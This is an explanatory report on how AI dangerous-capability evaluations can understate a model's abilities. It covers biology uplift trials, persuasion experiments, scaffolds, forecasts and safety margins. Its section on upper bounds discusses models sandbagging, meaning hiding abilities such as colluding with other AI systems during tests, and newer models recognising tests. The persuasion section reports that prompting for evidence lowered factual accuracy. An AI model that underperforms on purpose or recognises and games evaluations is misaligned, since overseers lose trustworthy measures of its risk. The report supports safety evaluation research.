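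The comparison with experts favored the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The written tests also had only ten participants, who each answered many questions, some with models and some without.

On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices assisted by models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, a model alone scored 0.605 and assisted novices scored 0.422. There was an elicitation gap among the novices too, since the models could produce better answers than the ones people submitted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some participants trusted the models too little.

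The reverse happened on Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But this part of the study had only 18 questions, and a few participants found questions from the test posted online, so it is weak evidence that people using models do better than models alone.

Models gave no measurable uplift on a long virology design task. Novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Both groups had received the paper that described the method, so the control group already had the most useful information. A model's benchmark score doesn't depend on what people can find without the model, so it would not reveal this lack of uplift.

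### Why the laboratory gain was smaller

The laboratory trial had too few successes to give a precise comparison. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence when they planned the trial. At the control group's actual, low completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The result of 5.2% against 6.6% is therefore poor evidence that models gave no uplift.

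Only 4 of the 77 people with models finished, so the true completion rate is unlikely to be above about 13%. Low statistical power therefore does not explain why so few finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%, and people relying only on benchmark results would probably have overestimated the rate too.

The novices in the laboratory may have used the models badly. According to the available records, two-fifths of them never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. But participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Zhang's novices also used the models imperfectly, and their accuracy still more than tripled. Weak elicitation probably reduced the gain in the laboratory, but it is unlikely to be the main reason the two studies' results differ.

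Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. The results for individual tasks fit it less well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells by eye, yet more than half the control group managed it. Models also raised the success rate by more percentage points on this task than on any other. They did not help with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right fragments and chemicals.

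In that task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with access to the models first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. The models may have lacked the ability, or an expert might have got the right answer from them with a better prompt. Researchers could find out by having experts try the same task with the same models.

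The most convincing explanation is that benchmarks don't measure much of what stops a novice from finishing. They mostly test one answer at a time, whereas a laboratory procedure fails if any essential step fails. In an invented ten-step procedure where a novice has a 75% chance of completing each step, about 6% of novices would finish. If a model raised the chance to 95% on three of the steps, it would score very well on questions about those steps, but only about 11% of novices would finish.

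Both studies used models from mid-2025, so they don't show how much a current model would add. They also can't distinguish the effects of different model generations within the trial period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through the laboratory trial, when participants had already had weeks of practice and could switch freely between models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since better interfaces or specialised biology tools could help novices more.

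### Developers' planning trials

Anthropic has run trials with a task that falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, adds that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

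According to Anthropic, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. Claude Opus 4 produced the largest improvement. Anthropic considered this trial along with other tests before releasing that model in May 2025. It decided that it could not rule out a significant increase in risk and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

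A planning trial shows that people can write better plans with a model, but it doesn't test whether they could carry them out. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of people with models than without them started each task, but this did not lead a larger share to complete the core sequence. So some of the uplift in a planning trial may disappear when people have to carry out their plans.

Groups this small also make it hard to compare successive models. With nine people in each of two groups, average scores would have to differ by about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. Participants' skill differs between trials, so if only the scores of people who had the models were compared, a higher score could reflect a better model or more skilled participants. A fair comparison would use each model's gain over its own control group, with the same rubric and similar recruits.

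In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no trial of this kind for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although OpenAI had published a study of people planning biological threats in 2024. Trials of newer models may be more informative with a different group of participants. Anthropic already treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as past its lower threshold, CB-1, so the remaining question is whether the model can replace scarce experts. To answer it, the participants would need to be trained scientists. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encourage the company to expand its evaluations with people.

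### What makes a model persuasive

None of these biology trials varied the model and the elicitation separately. Researchers have varied them separately for persuasion, which developers test because models could run influence campaigns. A persuasion experiment needs only a short conversation, so thousands of people can take part. But the participants are the people the model is meant to influence rather than its users, and the researchers do the eliciting, so these experiments measure a model's effect on people rather than uplift.

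*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Across the conditions tested, models shifted opinion by 9.4 points on average.

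The table gives the extra shift from each change. The middle column follows the convention in the first section.

| Change | Counts as | Extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, with the same post-training | Model | 1.83 points |
| Later version of GPT-4o, with new post-training by OpenAI | Model | 3.50 points |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | Elicitation | 2.29 points |
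| Separate model picks the most persuasive of several replies, for open-weight models | Elicitation | 2.32 points |
| The same method, for commercial models | Elicitation | 0.63 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, for open-weight models | Elicitation | 0.26 points (not significant) |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | Elicitation | 0.43 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and prompting will probably matter more than size. The new post-training of GPT-4o added more than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation. That comparison uses only two versions of the model, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them. But size also predicted persuasiveness poorly among commercial models. The later GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably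 much larger.

Elicitation could make up for a large difference between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, shifted opinion by about 6 points on its own. When a second model picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the shift rose to about 9 points, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved without this help. Testing Llama with only a plain prompt would have missed about a third of the 9-point effect.

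As in the cyber tests, the effects depended on one another. Asking for facts and evidence gave the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 a larger advantage over the older GPT-4o. Picking the best reply, however, helped the open-weight models more than the stronger commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models give more uniform answers, which leaves less to choose from.

The successful methods all led models to make more factual claims, though not always true ones. With the prompt for facts and evidence, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. A score for persuasion alone would show the gain in persuasiveness but not the drop in accuracy.

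### Models against expert persuaders

The 2025 experiments mostly compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

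The models shifted opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral conversation did. The debaters shifted it by 8.3 points, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. Debaters who then practised against the AI and studied its replies reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The models' lead depended on how fast and how much they could write. A model normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

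This experiment reverses the elicitation tests in earlier sections, since the researchers kept the models the same and removed an advantage instead of adding one. It shows that the models' lead did not come from making better use of each sentence. Someone running an influence campaign by text message has no reason to slow the model down, so the unrestricted result is more relevant for judging risk, provided people will read the long replies. The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people outside a study may not stay that long.

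In a separate experiment, Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. In the main experiments, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

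The average of about 13 points in 2026 is only slightly above the 11.8 points for the later GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, but the difference does not measure a year of progress. The later study used ten issues chosen by debaters, while the earlier one used 707, and it gave every model the type of prompt that had worked best before. Hackenburg and colleagues had also estimated in 2025 that the best combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points. Comparing only that estimate with the 2026 average would make it look as if models had become less persuasive.

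## Allowing for improvements made after a model is tested

A developer tests a model for a few weeks and may then offer it to users for a year or more. Over that time the weights stay the same, but people write better scaffolds, connect new tools and spend more on each run. A model that scored below a capability threshold before release can therefore cross it later. A new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one class of software flaws from 5% to 71%, and the rate reached 100% when the model also had several attempts.

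In the notation of the first section, the developer has measured S(model, today's elicitation), but the decision about safeguards depends on S(model, the best elicitation anyone achieves before the next test), which nobody can measure yet.

### What a low score can establish

If testers get a model to do a dangerous task, it has the ability, but if they fail, the conclusion depends on how good their elicitation was. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that testers would bring out the ability, if it exists, with probability *e*. After a failed test, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

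(1 − *e*) ÷ (2 − *e*)

A failed test would lower this chance from 50% to 9% if elicitation is strong (*e* = 90%), but only to 41% if it is weak (*e* = 30%), even though the score would be the same in both cases.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, build a mathematical model of this problem. They place all dangers on one scale from mild to severe. The AI system's true level is *y*ₜ, and the evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the most severe danger they have managed to demonstrate. Bova and his co-authors assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on *r*, the sensitivity of the tests at each level of danger:

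P(*ŷ* ≤ *x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the estimate is on average about 1/*k* below the true value. A system that has only just reached a threshold will almost certainly go undetected. Evaluators have a 95% chance of detecting it only once it is about 3/*k* past the threshold. If one unit on the scale is a typical generation's progress and *k* is 3, they would reach that 95% chance one generation late.

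Weak elicitation would lower *r*, which would increase the shortfall and lengthen the delay. The formula is more useful for showing this relationship than for calculating a real delay, because nobody has measured *r* for an actual set of tests. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution will usually be hard to quantify accurately.

### Two kinds of upper bound

Developers who rely on a low score need a reason to think the model won't do much better in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains that this can mean two different things.

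Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a person could get out of the model with prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The developer's own testers play the attacker, and the limit holds if they are at least as capable as the real attackers. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model.

This bound applies only while the deployment stays the same. When someone publishes a better scaffold, attackers and testers can both use it, and the developer can run the evaluation again. Retesting works as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and can still restrict the model. Once attackers have the weights, they can use any improvement that AI researchers later publish, and no test team can do all of that research in advance.

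Generalisation-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a model might do if real use brings out behaviour that the tests did not. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have imitated how a person would do the task despite having a better method. Developers can try to rule these out by prompting a helpful-only model or fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task.

Prompting a helpful-only model is enough if the developer has thought of the likely causes of underperformance and the helpful-only training has removed them. That training would probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful things, because the reluctance would show up often during it. But a model that sandbagged on only a few important tests might keep doing so.

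Fine-tuning can stop a model from hiding an ability only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for this. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other AI systems, and the collusion task is in the test half, the training may never affect this behaviour.

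The examples used for fine-tuning can also be worse than what the model could do by itself. AI agents working on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. Reinforcement learning can't reward a good strategy that the model deliberately avoids trying.

Redwood Research judged in its post that models at the time were not capable of such targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. A developer has to reassess this for each new model, since a more capable one may be better at recognising tests.

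### Whether an upper bound is possible

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, partly because models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack in testing might learn what it lacks during a real attempt. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, because nobody can write training examples for an undiscovered type of security flaw.

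The best reply is that a developer can decide on safeguards without knowing the model's absolute limit. The developer needs to estimate how likely someone with specified resources is to get the model past a threshold before the next test. Engineers and insurers routinely make decisions from such estimates. Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. They consider that feasible in principle but say that current evaluations don't achieve it.

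The reply is convincing when a company offers the model through its own interface and the attacker has little money or training. It is weaker for hostile states, whose abilities are mostly secret, though a state may find it easier to mount an attack without the model. It doesn't work for an AI system that acts on its own goals, because the system might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit. Even in the first case, the developer has to know roughly how fast elicitation improves.

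### Converting improvements into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much various techniques add to a model that has already gone through its main training. Ten points on a mathematics test may be harder to gain than ten points on a quiz, so they converted each improvement into the extra training computation, or compute, that would have produced it:

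compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.

For instance, OpenAI researchers improved a verifier, a model that picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. They had people check each step of the solutions it trained on, and the score rose by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

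Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from other papers. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Some examples are:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
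| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | The same |
| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | About 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 200 times |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many more people can afford to improve a model than to build one.

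These gains can also be expressed as time. If the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor *g* each year, a compute-equivalent gain of *G* equals ln *G* ÷ ln *g* years of growth. If compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold gain equals one year of growth and a twentyfold gain about 1.9 years. If compute grows more slowly, doubling every nine months, a fivefold gain equals about 21 months.

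By this conversion, a developer that left out a technique worth a fivefold gain would be testing something like last year's model. But the conversion counts only growth in compute. Developers also find better ways to train models, so a fivefold gain is worth less than a year of overall progress.

The estimates may not apply to current models. They come from systems such as GPT-3 and PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them, so the gains from these techniques are already in the model and an evaluator can't add them again. Davidson and his co-authors also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from somewhat newer models.

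Individual estimates were unreliable even at the time. Authors tend to choose benchmarks that favour their technique, and a benchmark on which extra training hardly helps will make any technique look enormously valuable. One estimate, for fine-tuning and majority voting on a set of mathematics problems, came to 1.2 million, which Davidson and his co-authors consider implausible. They also suspect that techniques yield less when combined, so multiplying their gains would exaggerate the total. For tasks that a model can't attempt without a scaffold, the plain model has no score to use for comparison.

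### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and then uses that rating to predict the model's benchmark score. On older data, this method had an average error of about 10 percentage points.

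The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple scaffold with up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025, so readers can check the forecasts for January 2026 against them. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges from professional competitions, and a score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

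| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close. Checking the low-elicitation forecast requires scores from a simple scaffold. SWE-bench's maintainers run models in the bare-bones mini-SWE-agent, which they say they don't tune for higher scores. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the best result with this scaffold in February 2026 was 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5. The low-elicitation forecast was therefore about 23 points too low.

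Pimpale and his co-authors expected strong elicitation to add 33 points. The best score overall was about 4 points above the best score with the simple scaffold. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The low-elicitation forecast was for 90% in January 2028. On this benchmark, recent models no longer needed elaborate scaffolds to reach high scores, and most of the rise under simple conditions came from improvements in the models.

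The comparison is inexact because the two simple scaffolds differ, and because Opus 4.5 ran with a high reasoning setting while the forecast didn't account for models that reason at length. Some of the later scores may also reflect answers that models had seen in training or looked up during the test. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that mini-SWE-agent gives a model unrestricted use of the command line.

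On Cybench, even the high-elicitation forecast was 16 points too low. It predicted that models would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval for that date starting in April. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved every challenge on every attempt, according to *Cybench*, a web page that collects Anthropic's results. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges, but leaving out five can't explain an error of this size.

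Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 11 points between low and high elicitation on Cybench, which they attributed to few people having tried hard to improve scores on it. A small measured gap can mean that better elicitation would add little, or that nobody has looked for more. People forecasting without the statistical method made a similar mistake. In a survey by the newsletter publisher AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecast for Cybench was 62%, although the 421 forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench.

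The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, but it was based on tests with little elicitation, while the actual figure is the best reported score on five of the seven tasks. We can't tell how much of the error came from underestimating the models and how much from the difference in elicitation.

### Setting a safety margin

A developer can allow for later improvements by acting before a model's score reaches the threshold. The gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold is the safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a margin. Under that policy, a task counted as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the threshold counted as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

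To set the margin from data, a developer could compare several existing models' scores at release with the best scores anyone later got from the same weights, then choose a margin large enough to cover nearly all of the gains. A margin equal to the average gain would be too small, since about half of models might gain more. The comparison should cover at least the time between the developer's tests, so testing more often would allow a smaller margin.

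The trigger also depends on whether the allowance is measured in percentage points or in odds. Better scaffolds raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by 29 points, multiplying its odds of success by about 3.3. For a threshold of 90%, subtracting 29 points gives a trigger of 61%, while dividing the odds by 3.3 gives 73%. Data from one model isn't enough to determine which method is right for another.

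The larger problem is that newer models may gain more from the same improvement. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards at a time horizon of 8 hours. Larger token budgets at most double its current model's horizon, so the developer sets the trigger at 4 hours. The next model has a horizon of 2 hours at the usual budget, well below the trigger. But the UK AI Security Institute's latest frontier estimates rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when it raised the budget twentyfold. A model with a similar gain would far exceed the 8-hour threshold, and the developer would have needed a trigger of about 1 hour to catch it.

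Margins measured on old models can also be too large for newer ones. In the Center for AI Safety's tests on SWE-Bench Pro, switching from a plain command-line scaffold to Codex added 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for GPT-5.4. It added nearly 15 for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, so even models from the same generation may need different margins. Too large a margin leads a developer to restrict a model that was never close to the threshold, but one that is too small leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

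Specifying a compute budget in the threshold removes part of this uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a threshold without one is "implicitly permissive at higher compute", since a model can stay below it when tested with little compute and exceed it when tested with more. If a developer tests at the largest budget a likely attacker could afford, its margin only needs to cover better methods and falling prices.

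No margin helps if the warning signs appear too late. Developers often use an easier ability as a warning sign, expecting it to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that a single improvement in elicitation could unlock both at once. If poor memory management were all that kept a model from completing both short and long attacks, one new scaffold could take it past the warning level and the threshold at the same time.

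A company that runs the model on its own servers can test the new scaffold and tighten its safeguards within days or weeks. Once it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them, so the margin would have to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people use the model.
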